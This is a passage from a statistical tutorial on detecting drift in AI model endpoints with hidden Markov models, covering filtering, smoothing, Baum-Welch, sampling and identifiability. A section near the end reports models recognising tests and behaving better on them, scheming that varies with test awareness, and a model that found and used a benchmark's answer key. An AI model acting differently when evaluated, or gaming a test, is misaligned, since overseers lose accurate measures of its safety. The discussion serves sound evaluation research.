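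Partial pooling works best with far more data than most testers have. *A Bayesian multilevel hidden Markov model with Poisson-lognormal emissions* (2024) tests its method on simulated groups of 50 individuals with 500 observations each, or 25,000 in total. Ten endpoints tested weekly for a year produce only 520 observations. Endpoints from one provider may also change together. One of Anthropic's 2025 bugs affected three models at the same time, and an analysis that treated the models as independent would count that bug as three separate events.

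### The forward recursion

Even if the tester knew every rate, there would be $2^{52}$ possible histories of a two-state endpoint over a year, or about 4.5 quadrillion. The forward recursion avoids listing them. Because next week's state depends only on this week's, the tester can work through the series one week at a time and keep only the current probability of each state. This is the filtered probability, which uses the readings up to that date. The recursion has three steps:

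1. **Predict.** Use last week's filtered probabilities and the transition probabilities to calculate the chance of each state this week, before looking at the new reading.
2. **Weigh.** Multiply each chance by the probability of the new reading in that state.
3. **Rescale.** Divide by the total, $c_t$, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

As a formula, with $\phi_t(j)$ for the filtered probability of state $j$ in week $t$:

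$$\phi_t(j) = \frac{f(x_t \mid S_t = j)\,\sum_i \phi_{t-1}(i)\,\gamma_{ij}}{c_t}$$

The total $c_t$ is also the probability of the reading in week $t$ given all the earlier ones. The logarithms of $c_1, \dots, c_T$ therefore sum to the log-likelihood, which measures how well a set of rates fits the whole series. Mews and colleagues recommend rescaling every week because the unscaled products soon become too small for a computer to store.

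Suppose that the endpoint in the invented series was certainly in state A last week, that the chance of a switch is 2% a week in each direction, and that this week's reading is 15 failures out of 200. The likelihood ratio compares how probable this reading is in the two states:

$$\frac{0.08^{15} \times 0.92^{185}}{0.04^{15} \times 0.96^{185}} \approx 12.5$$

Before the reading, the probability of state B was 0.02, so the odds were 0.02 to 0.98. Multiplying by 12.5 gives odds of about 0.255 to 1, which is a probability of 0.20. The reading is strong evidence for state B, but a switch in any given week is so unlikely that state A is still more likely.

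Now suppose the next reading is also 15. The endpoint could be in state B either because it was already there and stayed or because it has just switched. The predicted probability is

$$0.20 \times 0.98 + 0.80 \times 0.02 \approx 0.21$$

The odds are 0.27 to 1, and multiplying by 12.5 again gives 3.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.77.

The starting assumption matters in a short series. If the tester had not known which state the endpoint started in and had given each a probability of one half, the first reading of 15 would have raised the probability of state B to 0.93.

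### Discounting correlated evidence

The calculation above assumes that the 200 answers are independent. If shocks shared by a whole run make the variance of the count 2.5 times what the binomial formula predicts, the 200 answers carry only as much information as 80 independent ones. The paraphrase example gave the same effective sample size, but unlike the reduction there, this one applies to week-to-week changes on a fixed suite.

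A quick correction is to raise the likelihood ratio to the power 80/200, or 0.4, as if the tester had seen 6 failures in 80 prompts. This lowers the ratio from 12.5 to about 2.7 and also lowers the probabilities.

| Probability of state B | 200 independent answers | Effective sample size of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first reading | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| After one reading of 15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| After two readings of 15 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

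A tester who investigates once state B is more likely than not would start after the second reading if the answers were independent. With the discount, the tester would start after the fourth consecutive reading of 15.

The discount is a rough approximation. It shrinks every log likelihood ratio by the same proportion, although a shared shock explains some readings better than others. At 15 failures, the discounted likelihood ratio is 2.7, close to the 3.0 given by a beta-binomial distribution with the same variance. At 20 failures, the discount gives 12 and the beta-binomial gives 9.5. The tester can use the discount to check whether correlated errors could change a decision, but should use the beta-binomial or a model with a shock term in the final analysis.

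The binomial variance can also be too high. If the prompts differ widely in difficulty and shared shocks are small, a fixed suite may have only half that variance. The same rough method then squares the likelihood ratio, to about 156, and a single reading of 15 raises the probability of state B to 0.76. The same reading can give a probability of 0.05, 0.20 or 0.76, depending on a noise level that the tester can measure only with repeated runs.

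### Backward smoothing

Filtered probabilities suit a tester who has to decide now whether to investigate. Smoothed probabilities are better for working out when a past change took place, because they use the whole series, including readings taken after the change.

The calculation adds a second pass, from the last week back to the first. Let $\beta_t(i)$ be the probability of all the readings after week $t$ if the endpoint is in state $i$ that week. In the last week, no readings remain, so $\beta_T(i) = 1$. For earlier weeks,

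$$\beta_t(i) = \sum_j \gamma_{ij}\,f(x_{t+1} \mid S_{t+1} = j)\,\beta_{t+1}(j)$$

The smoothed probability $w_t(i)$ is proportional to $\phi_t(i)\,\beta_t(i)$.

After the first reading of 15, the filtered probability of state B was 0.20. To see how the second reading of 15 revises it, set the probability of that reading to 1 in state A and 12.5 in state B, since only the ratio matters. Then

$$\beta_1(A) = 0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 12.5 \approx 1.23$$
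$$\beta_1(B) = 0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 12.5 \approx 12.2$$

The second reading therefore favours state B in week 1 by about 10 to 1, slightly less than 12.5 to 1 because the endpoint could have switched between the two weeks. This raises the odds of state B in week 1 from 0.255 to about 2.5, and the probability from 0.20 to 0.72.

A third reading can reverse this conclusion. The table continues the example with a count of 8, the average for state A.

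| Week | Failures | Probability of B at the time | Revised after week 2 | Revised after week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.19 | | 0.19 |

A reading of 8 is about 14 times as probable in state A as in state B. If the endpoint was in state B for the first two weeks, it either switched back, which has a chance of only 2%, or stayed in state B and produced an unusually low count. Both are less likely than the endpoint staying in state A throughout and producing two unusually high readings. That history now has a probability of about 0.75. For a longer series, the Viterbi algorithm finds the most likely history without listing every possible one.

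The revision helps date a change but can mislead someone judging an earlier decision. A tester who opened an investigation in week 2 acted on a probability of 0.77, but a chart drawn a week later would show 0.24 for week 2. The tester should therefore save the filtered probabilities as they come in and clearly label which probabilities are filtered and which are revised.

### The Baum-Welch algorithm

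So far, the failure rates and switching rates have been known. The Baum-Welch algorithm estimates them by alternating between the states and the rates. It is a version of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting models with hidden parts:

1. Choose starting values for all the rates.
2. Run the forward and backward passes to calculate the smoothed probability of each state in each week, and of each pair of states in neighbouring weeks.
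3. Re-estimate the rates, using those probabilities as weights.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the log-likelihood stops rising.

The smoothed probability that the endpoint was in state $i$ in week $t-1$ and in state $j$ in week $t$ is

$$\xi_t(i,j) = \frac{\phi_{t-1}(i)\,\gamma_{ij}\,f(x_t \mid S_t=j)\,\beta_t(j)}{\sum_{k,l}\phi_{t-1}(k)\,\gamma_{kl}\,f(x_t \mid S_t=l)\,\beta_t(l)}$$

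For the weekly suite of 200 prompts with binomial noise, the new estimates are

$$\hat\gamma_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{T} \xi_t(i,j)}{\sum_{t=2}^{T} w_{t-1}(i)}, \qquad \hat p_i = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t(i)\,x_t}{200\,\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t(i)}$$

Each transition probability is the expected number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$, divided by the expected number of weeks the endpoint spent in state $i$, excluding the final week. Each failure rate $\hat p_i$ is an average of the observed weekly failure rates, with more weight on weeks when the endpoint was probably in state $i$.

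In the three-week example, the weights for state B are 0.23, 0.24 and 0.19. The weighted count is $0.23 \times 15 + 0.24 \times 15 + 0.19 \times 8 \approx 8.5$ failures in about 131 answers. The first update would therefore lower state B's failure rate from 8% to 6.5% and raise state A's from 4% to 6.3%. The rates become almost equal because three readings are far too few to estimate both. A tester with a short series should take at least some of the rates from earlier data or a prior.

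If the tester adds an update indicator or uses a beta-binomial distribution, the simple updates no longer work and the third step needs its own numerical search. Mews and colleagues prefer to skip Baum-Welch and maximise the log-likelihood from the forward recursion directly with a general-purpose optimiser. This is usually fast and requires few code changes when the tester alters the model, but the optimiser can become numerically unstable with complex models.

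Baum-Welch also slows down when the states overlap. Rydén measured this on a three-state series whose averages were 2 units apart, using noise with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Near the solution, each round multiplied the remaining error by about 0.3, 0.89 and 0.97 respectively, so reducing the error a thousandfold takes about 6, 60 and 230 rounds. In the invented series, states A and B are about 2.4 standard deviations apart with binomial noise but only 1.5 apart with the larger shared shocks, which is close to the 1.3 in Rydén's slowest case.

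### Local maxima and multiple starts

A round of Baum-Welch never lowers the likelihood, but the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, a solution that is better than nearby solutions but not the best overall. In a drift series, state B might cover a long, mild decline in one solution and a single extreme week in another. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many random starting values and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

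The number of starts needed depends heavily on whether the model has too many states. Helske simulated data from a three-state model and fitted models to the data from 400 different starts. Baum-Welch reached the best solution 99.5% of the time with three states, but only 13.5% of the time with four. At the lower rate, 20 starts would all miss the best solution about one time in 18. Helske also fitted six states to data from a four-state model. Without regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values, two other algorithms succeeded in at most 0.5% of starts.

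These rates come from 50,000 observations per dataset, so they don't transfer directly to a series of 52 readings, but the practical lesson still applies, and Rydén's experience supports it. Rydén used 50 starts for each fit to 1,700 days of stock market returns, and warned that with only about ten, a larger model could appear to fit worse than the smaller model it contains. The larger model's best fit can't be worse, so such a result shows that the search has failed. A tester should also check that several different starts reach the same best solution. If only one does, more starts might find a better one.

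### Bayesian sampling

Baum-Welch returns one best value for each rate. If the tester then calculates state probabilities as though those values were exact, the probabilities will usually be too confident. Bayesian sampling instead produces thousands of plausible sets of rates, and averaging over them carries the uncertainty into the state probabilities. The most common method for hidden Markov models is Gibbs sampling. For the two-state series with binomial noise, one round, or sweep, goes as follows:

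1. Take the current guess at the state in each week as if it were known.
2. Draw each state's failure rate from a beta distribution, based on the prior and the failures in the weeks assigned to that state.
3. Draw each switching rate from a beta distribution, based on the prior and the number of switches and stays in the guessed history.
4. Draw a new history of states, given the new rates. Run the forward recursion to the end, draw the last week's state, and then work backwards one week at a time.

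Rydén ran 11,000 sweeps and discarded the first 1,000 because they might still have depended on the starting values. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues ran 12,000, discarded the first 2,000 and kept every second sweep after that, which left 5,000 samples. The share of samples in which the endpoint is in state B in a given week estimates the smoothed probability of state B for that week.

Successive samples resemble each other because each new history depends on rates drawn using the previous history. In Rydén's example, doubling the noise from 0.5 to 1 strengthened this dependence enough that a sampler would need about ten times as many sweeps for the same precision, before allowing for the greater uncertainty in the rates. McClintock and colleagues often prefer samplers that draw only the rates and use the forward recursion to sum over all histories. Such a sampler also suits the shared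 shocks and update indicators, for which the simple beta draws no longer work.

Label switching is a problem specific to models of this kind. The readings don't determine which state should be called A. If the priors treat the states alike, swapping the names and all the matching rates gives exactly the same fit. With two states there are two equivalent solutions, and with four there are 24. A sampler may swap the names partway through a run. If it used each naming for half the run, the average failure rate would be 6% for both "A" and "B", though no sample contained a state with a failure rate near 6%.

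For a single suite, the tester can define state A as the one with the lower failure rate. With several suites, ordering the states by failure rate on one suite may not work, because the states might differ mainly on another. Rydén prefers to run the sampler without any such rule and name the states afterwards. *label.switching* (Papastamoulis, 2015) provides eight algorithms for this in the statistical language R.

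Relabelling can't repair a sampler that has explored too little. *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026) points out that a sampler may not have moved adequately between the equivalent solutions before relabelling. Missing one of these solutions does no harm in itself, because it contains nothing new, but a sampler that never moves between them may also fail to move between different explanations of the same readings. Helske warns that Gibbs samplers can stay near one solution and give the false impression that it is the only one. The tester should therefore run several chains from different starting points here too.

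### Computing cost

Most drift series take little computing time. The work in one forward pass grows with the length of the series and the square of the number of states, so a year of weekly readings with two states needs a few hundred multiplications. Going from three states to four multiplies the work by about 1.8.

Sampling takes longer than finding a single best fit, but it can be faster than other ways of measuring uncertainty. To estimate one end of an interval for a single parameter, Rydén refitted the model with Baum-Welch to 661 simulated datasets, which took 2,177 seconds on a computer of the time. Gibbs sampling would have reached the same precision in about 237 seconds.

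A badly specified model can take much longer to fit. Helske fitted a large simulated dataset with the Bayesian software Stan, using 16 parallel chains. The fit took 37 minutes with the correct four states and almost 12 hours with five. With five states, the standard convergence statistic still looked acceptable, but the sampler had 24 failures of a kind that can bias the results. With three states, the chains had produced different results after 32 minutes. An unusually slow fit is therefore a reason to simplify the model before running it for longer.

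## When the data can separate drift from noise

A fitting algorithm returns failure rates and switching probabilities even when the readings don't contain enough information to determine them. A model is identifiable if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its parameters uniquely. A hidden Markov model of a drift series is usually identifiable, as long as the noise in one week is unrelated to the noise in the next. If the noise persists, as it does after a change of judge, the readings alone can't separate it from drift.

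### Covariance between weeks

Drift and noise both make readings vary, but for different lengths of time. An endpoint in state B this week will probably still be in state B next week, so a real rise in failures affects several readings in a row, while an unlucky draw of answers affects only one.

To make this exact, write the reading in week $t$ as

$$X_t = m + d\,Z_t + e_t$$

Here $Z_t$ is 1 in state B and 0 in state A, $m$ is the average reading in state A, and $d$ is the gap between the states. The noise $e_t$ averages zero in both states and is independent from week to week. The endpoint moves from A to B with probability $a$ and from B to A with probability $b$. If $q_k$ is the probability that it will be in state B $k$ weeks from now, then

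$$q_{k+1} = (1-b)\,q_k + a\,(1-q_k) = a + c\,q_k, \qquad c = 1-a-b$$

In the long run, this probability settles at $p = a/(a+b)$, the share of weeks that the endpoint spends in state B. Subtracting $p$ from both sides gives $q_{k+1} - p = c\,(q_k - p)$, so the difference from the long-run share is multiplied by $c$ each week, and $c$ therefore measures persistence. If the endpoint is in state B now, then $q_0 = 1$ and $q_k = p + (1-p)c^k$.

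The covariance of two readings measures how far they rise and fall together. For readings $k$ weeks apart, with $k$ at least 1, the independent noise drops out:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_t, X_{t+k}) = d^2\,(p\,q_k - p^2) = d^2\,p(1-p)\,c^k$$

The noise contributes only at $k=0$, where it adds its own variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_t) = d^2\,p(1-p) + \sigma^2$$

In the invented weekly series, the gap is 8 failures and the chance of switching is 2% in each direction, so $p$ is one half and $c$ is 0.96. The state contributes a variance of $64 \times \tfrac14 = 16$. Binomial noise has a variance of 7.7 in state A and 14.7 in state B, or 11.2 on average, so the total variance is 27.2. The covariance is 15.4 for readings one week apart and 14.7 for those two weeks apart.

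A tester could recover the persistence and both variances from those last three numbers alone. Dividing 14.7 by 15.4 gives the persistence, 0.96. Dividing 15.4 by 0.96 gives the state's variance, 16, and the remaining variance, 11.2, is noise.

Heise (1969) applied the same reasoning to surveys that put one question to the same people several times. With two rounds, a low correlation between the answers could mean that the question was unreliable or that people had changed. With three rounds, a researcher can separate the two. Hargens, Reskin and Allison (1976), in *Problems in Estimating Measurement Error From Panel Data*, give formulas for the covariances, which reduce to

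$$\text{reliability} = \frac{r_{12}\,r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first and second rounds, and so on. Reliability here means the share of the variance that comes from real differences. In the invented series, the correlations are 0.565 for neighbouring weeks and 0.542 for weeks two apart, which gives a reliability of 0.59, the same as 16 divided by 27.2.

### Telling a wide gap from frequent drift

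Covariances show how much the state contributes to the variance, but not how large the gap between the states is or how often the endpoint is in the worse one. The two invented endpoints below have the same average, the same variance and the same covariance at every time lag.

| | First endpoint | Second endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates in the two states | 4% and 8% | 5% and 10% |
| Share of weeks in the worse state | 50% | 20% |
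| Average failures per week | 12 | 12 |
| Variance of the readings | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Covariance $k$ weeks apart | $16 \times 0.96^k$ | $16 \times 0.96^k$ |

To tell the two endpoints apart, the tester can take three consecutive readings, subtract the average from each and multiply the results. The expected product is $d^3\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\,c^2$. It is zero for the first endpoint, because the expected readings in its good and bad periods are equally far from the average. It is about 88 for the second, because its bad periods are rarer than its good ones and their expected readings are further from the average.

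Three consecutive readings are also enough in a much more general setting. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, consider a model with $r$ hidden states and $\kappa$ possible readings. They prove that the probabilities of all possible runs of $2k+1$ consecutive readings determine the parameters, apart from the names of the states, if

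$$\binom{k+\kappa-1}{\kappa-1} \ge r$$

A suite of 200 prompts can give 201 different readings, from 0 failures to 200. With $k=1$, the left side is 201, so runs of three readings are enough for any realistic number of states. If the tester recorded only "good" or "bad" each week, three states would require runs of five. Either way, the tester would need to know how often each possible run occurs, which takes far more than three or five weeks of data.

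Given the state in the middle week, the proof treats the readings before, during and after that week as independent. Their joint probabilities therefore form a three-way table that is a weighted sum of simple tables, one for each state. By a theorem of Joseph Kruskal, such a table usually splits into these parts in only one way. Two rounds of a survey are not enough because they give only a two-way table, which can split in many ways.

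The theorem covers almost all parameter values, meaning that values drawn at random have zero probability of being exceptions. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin, 2013) gives explicit conditions without assuming a particular shape for the noise. For two states, these conditions require $c$ to be nonzero and the states to have different distributions of readings.

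It is useful not to have to assume a shape for the noise, because real evaluation noise is rarely binomial. A model that assumes binomial noise can infer two states from the spread of the readings alone. In the invented series, a single failure rate of 6% would give a variance of 11.3, far below 27.2. But shocks shared by a whole run could produce the same extra spread in an endpoint that never changed. The order of the readings separates the two explanations, because shocks that are independent from week to week produce no covariance between weeks.

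Allman and colleagues also assume that the analyst knows the number of states, that the rates stay constant and that the chain has settled into its long-run pattern. A no-return model breaks the last assumption, because the endpoint always ends up in its final state. A single series then contains each switch only once, and testing for longer gives no more information about the earlier states.

### How much data the separation needs

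Identifiability is a statement about unlimited data. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, ask how many readings a two-state model needs when the data are close to independent. This can happen in three ways: the endpoint almost never enters (or almost never leaves) one state, its state this week says little about next week's, or the two states produce similar readings. In the worst case, the number of readings must be at least of the order of

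$$\frac{1}{\delta^2\,\epsilon^4\,\zeta^6}$$

where $\delta$ is the smaller switching probability, $\epsilon$ is the size of $c$, and $\zeta$ is the distance between the two emission distributions. Halving the switching probability multiplies the data needed by 4, halving the persistence by 16, and halving the distance between the distributions by 64. More prompts per run or a less noisy judge would increase that distance, so improving each reading can be worth more than extending the series.

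The formula gives ratios rather than a number of weeks because the constants are unknown. It also assumes that the endpoint moves between its states reasonably often. When an endpoint rarely switches in either direction, like the one in the invented series, the main problem is the shortage of switches. Even if the tester could see the state directly, a year of weekly observations would estimate the share of time in state B only about as precisely as two independent observations. Estimating the switching rate to within about 25% takes about 16 switches, which means 15 years of data from one endpoint or one year from 16 similar ones.

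Faster recovery produces more switches but a weaker signal. Suppose the weekly chance of decline stays at 2% and the weekly chance of recovery is 40%, roughly the rate implied by Anthropic's three coding-tool changes.

| | Recovery 2% a week | Recovery 40% a week |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weeks in state B | 50% | 4.8% |
| Persistence $c$ | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Variance from the state | 16 | 2.9 |
| Variance from noise | 11.2 | 8.0 |
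| Correlation, one week apart | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Correlation, four weeks apart | 0.50 | 0.03 |

With 52 independent readings, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.14 in either direction, nearly as large as the 0.15 in the right-hand column. The tester would need more than six years of weekly readings for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. Heise's formula is even less stable here because it divides by the correlation between readings two weeks apart. The true value of that correlation is 0.09, but the estimate could easily be zero or negative.

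Survey researchers have had the same difficulty. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* reports that estimates from three rounds can vary widely from sample to sample, especially when the true quantity is not very stable. Small departures from the Markov property can also bias the estimates badly. This bias could arise when a provider ships updates on a fixed schedule.

### Noise that persists

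So far, the noise has been independent from week to week. Now add a slow error $u_t$, such as a judge that is strict for some months and lenient for others, with variance $v$ and persistence $g$. If it is unrelated to the endpoint's state, the covariance becomes

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_t, X_{t+k}) = d^2\,p(1-p)\,c^k + v\,g^k$$

When $g$ equals $c$, the tester can estimate only the sum $d^2p(1-p) + v$. Any division of that sum between the model and the judge fits the data equally well.

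In the extreme case, the judge could produce the whole pattern. Suppose the endpoint in the invented series never leaves state A, but its judge has a 2% chance each week of switching between two versions. The lenient version marks 4% of answers as failures and the strict one marks 8%. Every possible series of readings then has the same probability as if the endpoint were switching states and the judge were constant. Neither more weeks of data nor a better algorithm could distinguish the two cases. A Bayesian analysis would still divide the pattern between model and judge, but that division would come entirely from the prior.

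If the judge and the endpoint change at different speeds, a long series could reveal a fast component and a slow one, but not which belongs to the judge. Running the suite several times on the same day doesn't distinguish them either, because all the runs share that day's judge.

Short-lived drift can also look like noise. Anthropic's instruction to be brief lasted four days, so it could have affected at most one weekly reading. A hidden Markov model separates persistent changes in the readings from temporary ones, so it separates drift from noise only if real changes last and errors are temporary.

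Hargens and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted a four-round version of Heise's model to the number of articles that the *Science Citation Index* listed for 240 chemists in each year from 1965 to 1968. The fit was excellent, but the results were hard to believe. More than a third of the variance was supposedly counting error, and the chemists' true output was almost perfectly stable, with a correlation of 0.95 from one year to the next.

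Hargens and colleagues then counted the 1967 articles again in a separate index, *Chemical Abstracts*. A model that treated the two counts as independent measurements of the same output fitted badly. They concluded that each chemist's propensity to publish was stable, while the number of articles varied from year to year. On this account, the index counts had a reliability of 0.94, and the first model had treated real variation as error.

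The second count didn't settle the question statistically, because a rival model fitted exactly as well. That model kept the original account but allowed strongly correlated errors in the two indexes. Hargens and colleagues rejected it because they could think of no reason why two separate organisations would miscount the same chemists in the same way. A tester faces the same choice when two judges agree, but two language models may well share mistakes if they learned from similar data.

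### Evidence from surveys and registers

Social scientists have used models of this kind since the 1950s. As Bartolucci and colleagues recount, Wiggins proposed in a 1955 thesis that observed change mixes true change with measurement error. Even small errors can make change look much more common than it is. Pankowska (2020), in *Measurement error*, cites a calculation in which 5% of people truly change category between two surveys and each survey misclassifies 5% of people at random. The observed rate of change is then 13.5%.

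How errors distort measured change depends on whether they repeat. Bassi, Hagenaars and colleagues (2000) write in *Estimating True Changes* that independent errors usually make change look too frequent, while correlated errors usually make it look too rare. Similarly, a judge that makes random mistakes creates false changes in a weekly series, while one that overlooks the same kind of harmful answer every week can hide a real decline.

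Dutch researchers Pankowska, Bakker and colleagues (2020) studied dependent interviewing, in which interviewers remind people of their previous answer. They found that it reduced random error but came with a high probability of copying old mistakes. In 2009, with the reminders, 7% of temporary workers appeared to move to a permanent contract between interviews, compared with 11% in 2010, without them. The estimated true rate was 5% in both years. A human grader who can see last week's verdict might produce a similarly smooth series, so testers should hide earlier verdicts.

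Pavlopoulos and Vermunt (2015), in *Measuring temporary employment*, addressed persistent errors by linking survey answers from 11,632 people to an official register of jobs. Employers typically updated the register only once a year, so a wrong contract type could stay there for months. Their hidden Markov model treated the true contract type as the hidden state, with the survey and the register as two readings of it, and allowed register errors to repeat over time.

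The survey showed 5.7% of temporary workers moving to a permanent contract within three months, and the register showed 8.5%. Pankowska's corrected estimate was 3.2%, so roughly half of the apparent moves never happened. The register's errors were strongly persistent, yet it showed more change than the survey. Persistent errors therefore don't always make change look rarer, so a tester can't correct for them by adjusting every estimate in the same direction.

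Pankowska explains that with a single source, a model can't include both correlated errors and rates that vary over time, even with more than three rounds. Models with correlated errors alone are often only weakly identifiable. A related study, *How linkage error affects hidden Markov model estimates*, calls the assumption of independent errors often unrealistic and untestable, and recommends linking independent sources.

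### Information that breaks the tie

To attribute a persistent change, the tester needs a measurement that the suspected error affects differently from the endpoint's behaviour.

| Possible cause of a lasting shift | Information that helps | What the tester must assume |
|---|---|---|
| The judge changed | Rescored anchor items | The change affects anchors and new answers alike |
| The testing software changed | A pinned control model | The change affects both models alike |
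| The provider keeps the tester's account on one model variant | Readings from several accounts | The provider assigns accounts independently |
| The model trained on the prompts | Fresh private prompts | The new prompts are equally difficult |

The covariance formula shows how a control model helps. Let $Y_t$ be the control's reading, which shares the slow error $u_t$ but has no changing state. Then

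$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_t, Y_{t+k}) = v\,g^k$$

Suppose the deployed model's readings in neighbouring weeks have a covariance of 15.4, and its reading one week has a covariance of 3.8 with the control's reading the next. The shared error then accounts for about a quarter of the 15.4, and the endpoint's state accounts for the remaining 11.6. These figures are also invented, and a real tester would need a long series to estimate such covariances well.

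Using several suites and several judges applies the same idea. Oberski, Kirchner and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models*, work with several quantities, each measured by more than one method. In the standard linear version, the correlation between measurements of two different quantities is

$$\lambda\lambda'\,r + \gamma\gamma'$$

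The first term is the true correlation $r$, weakened by the unreliability of the two measurements. The second appears only when both measurements use the same method. For example, suppose the readings from two safety suites correlate at 0.5 when the same judge scores both, but at 0.3 when different judges score them. If the judges are equally reliable, the shared judge accounts for the extra 0.2. Oberski and colleagues need at least three quantities, so a tester would want three suites and two judges.

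When two judges score the same answers, both scores depend on which answers happened to be sampled and on any blind spots the judges share. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a survey and a tax register.

The change record can also help, because its evidence about changes in state doesn't pass through the judge. In *A capture-recapture hidden Markov model framework*, Brown, Matechou and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in data on migrants in Sweden. They treat a person's appearance in a job or benefits register as an uncertain sign that the person is in the country, but use records of emigration and death as evidence of the transition itself. An announced update is weaker evidence than a death record, since it may leave safety behaviour unchanged. The judge may also have changed in the same week.

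### When a score changes its meaning

A new version of a model can change how its score relates to its behaviour in use, even with a perfect judge and unchanged prompts. The new version may have trained on the test prompts or be better at recognising tests. The emission distribution then changes at the same time as the hidden state, and the tester sees only their combined effect.

Suppose an update to the invented endpoint lowers its failure rate on the suite from 8% to 4%. The model may have become safer everywhere. Alternatively, it may still fail 8% of the time in ordinary use but now recognise half of the test prompts and refuse all of those. Its failure rate on the suite would be

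$$0.5 \times 8\% + 0.5 \times 0\% = 4\%$$

A hidden Markov model would detect a switch from state B to state A in both cases and date it correctly. The deployed model has really changed in both cases, but users are safer only in the first.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as a model's average score in test-like contexts minus its average score in contexts that resemble ordinary use. It proves that an average over both kinds of context can't reveal this gap. For example, one model might always misbehave in tests and never in ordinary use, while another misbehaves half the time in both. If half the prompts come from each context, both models score 50%. A weekly safety suite is even less able to reveal the gap, because it may contain no prompts that resemble ordinary use.

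Evidence that models recognise tests is now fairly strong. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs of recognition in about 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding and 26% of problems in a software benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Recognition doesn't necessarily change behaviour, but if a model recognised a random 16% of prompts and behaved perfectly on them, a true failure rate of 8% would appear as 6.7%. The distortion could be larger if the model mostly recognised prompts it would otherwise fail.

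Research by OpenAI and Apollo Research provides more direct evidence that recognising tests affects models' safety scores. Training against scheming reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test and decreased when they introduced such reasoning. Part of the improvement after training could therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

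Recognising a test can also raise a model's capability scores. In an incident Anthropic reported in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was probably taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found and used the answer key.

The tester can narrow the claim by defining the hidden state as the model's behaviour on the suite. The analysis then remains valid, but a move to state A no longer means that the model has become safer for users. A harmful answer on the suite still shows, without further testing, that the model can produce one, however it behaves elsewhere.

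To support the broader claim, the tester can present the same requests in two forms, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and track the difference in behaviour. Both forms must be scored by the same rule, or a difference in scoring could look like a difference in behaviour. Some tasks, such as competitive benchmarks, have no realistic everyday version. Harmful requests are easier to present as ordinary use because real users send them too, but a model may still recognise the test, and the measured gap will then be too small.

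Detecting a change in the gap takes more data than detecting a change in the score. In the example, the test-like failure rate falls from 8% to 4% while the rate in ordinary use stays at 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the tester would need about 1,300 independent answers in each form both before and after the update. That is six or seven weekly runs of 200 prompts in each form on either side of the update, so the tester has to start the ordinary-use runs well before it.

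## Irregular and selectively chosen evaluation dates

The calculations so far assume one test a week. In practice, testers miss weeks, run a suite twice in a day when something looks wrong, or return to an endpoint after months away. A continuous-time hidden Markov model can handle gaps of any length, but in its usual form it assumes that the test dates are unrelated to the AI model's behaviour. If complaints prompt extra tests, the dates are evidence about the hidden state, and an analysis that ignores this can be badly biased.

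### Transition rates

A continuous-time model replaces the weekly transition probabilities with transition rates. For two states, these form the matrix

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} -q_{AB} & q_{AB} \\ q_{BA} & -q_{BA} \end{pmatrix}$$

In a very short time $h$, an endpoint in state A moves to state B with a probability of about $q_{AB}h$. The transition matrix for that short time is therefore about $I + Qh$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which represents no change. To cover a longer gap $t$, the tester can divide it into $n$ short steps and multiply their matrices together. As the steps shrink, the product approaches the matrix exponential:

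$$\Gamma(t) = \lim_{n\to\infty}\left(I + \frac{Qt}{n}\right)^n = \exp(Qt)$$

With two states, the chance that an endpoint now in state A will be in state B after a gap $t$ is

$$\frac{q_{AB}}{q_{AB}+q_{BA}}\left(1 - e^{-(q_{AB}+q_{BA})t}\right)$$

The 2% weekly chance in the invented series corresponds to a rate of 0.0204 a week, which is slightly above 0.02 because the endpoint can switch more than once in a week.

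The forward recursion stays the same, except that its first step uses $\Gamma(t)$, where $t$ is the actual gap since the last test. A weekly series with a few missed weeks doesn't need this, because the tester can skip the weighing step in those weeks. For truly irregular dates, Mews and colleagues advise against forcing the readings onto a regular grid, because thinning or averaging them discards information and interpolating between them adds error.

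Continuous-time models also assume what Mews and colleagues call the snapshot property, which means that a reading depends only on the state at the moment of measurement. An evaluation suite that finishes in an hour nearly satisfies this, but a failure rate averaged over two weeks of user conversations does not, because the endpoint may have changed state in that time.

### How a test result ages

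The older a test result is, the weaker it is as evidence of how the model behaves now. At 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, the chance of at least one change in the quarter after a test is $1 - e^{-0.86/4}$, or 19%. However, that rate counts changes of every kind, comes mostly from open-weight models and varies widely between providers.

The table compares this with the invented series. The endpoint was certainly in state A at the last test, and the next test gives 15 failures out of 200.

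| Gap since the last test | At least one change, at 0.86 a year | In state B, before the new reading | In state B, after a reading of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.6% | 2% | 20% |
| 4 weeks | 6% | 8% | 50% |
| 13 weeks | 19% | 21% | 76% |
| 26 weeks | 35% | 33% | 86% |
| 52 weeks | 58% | 44% | 91% |

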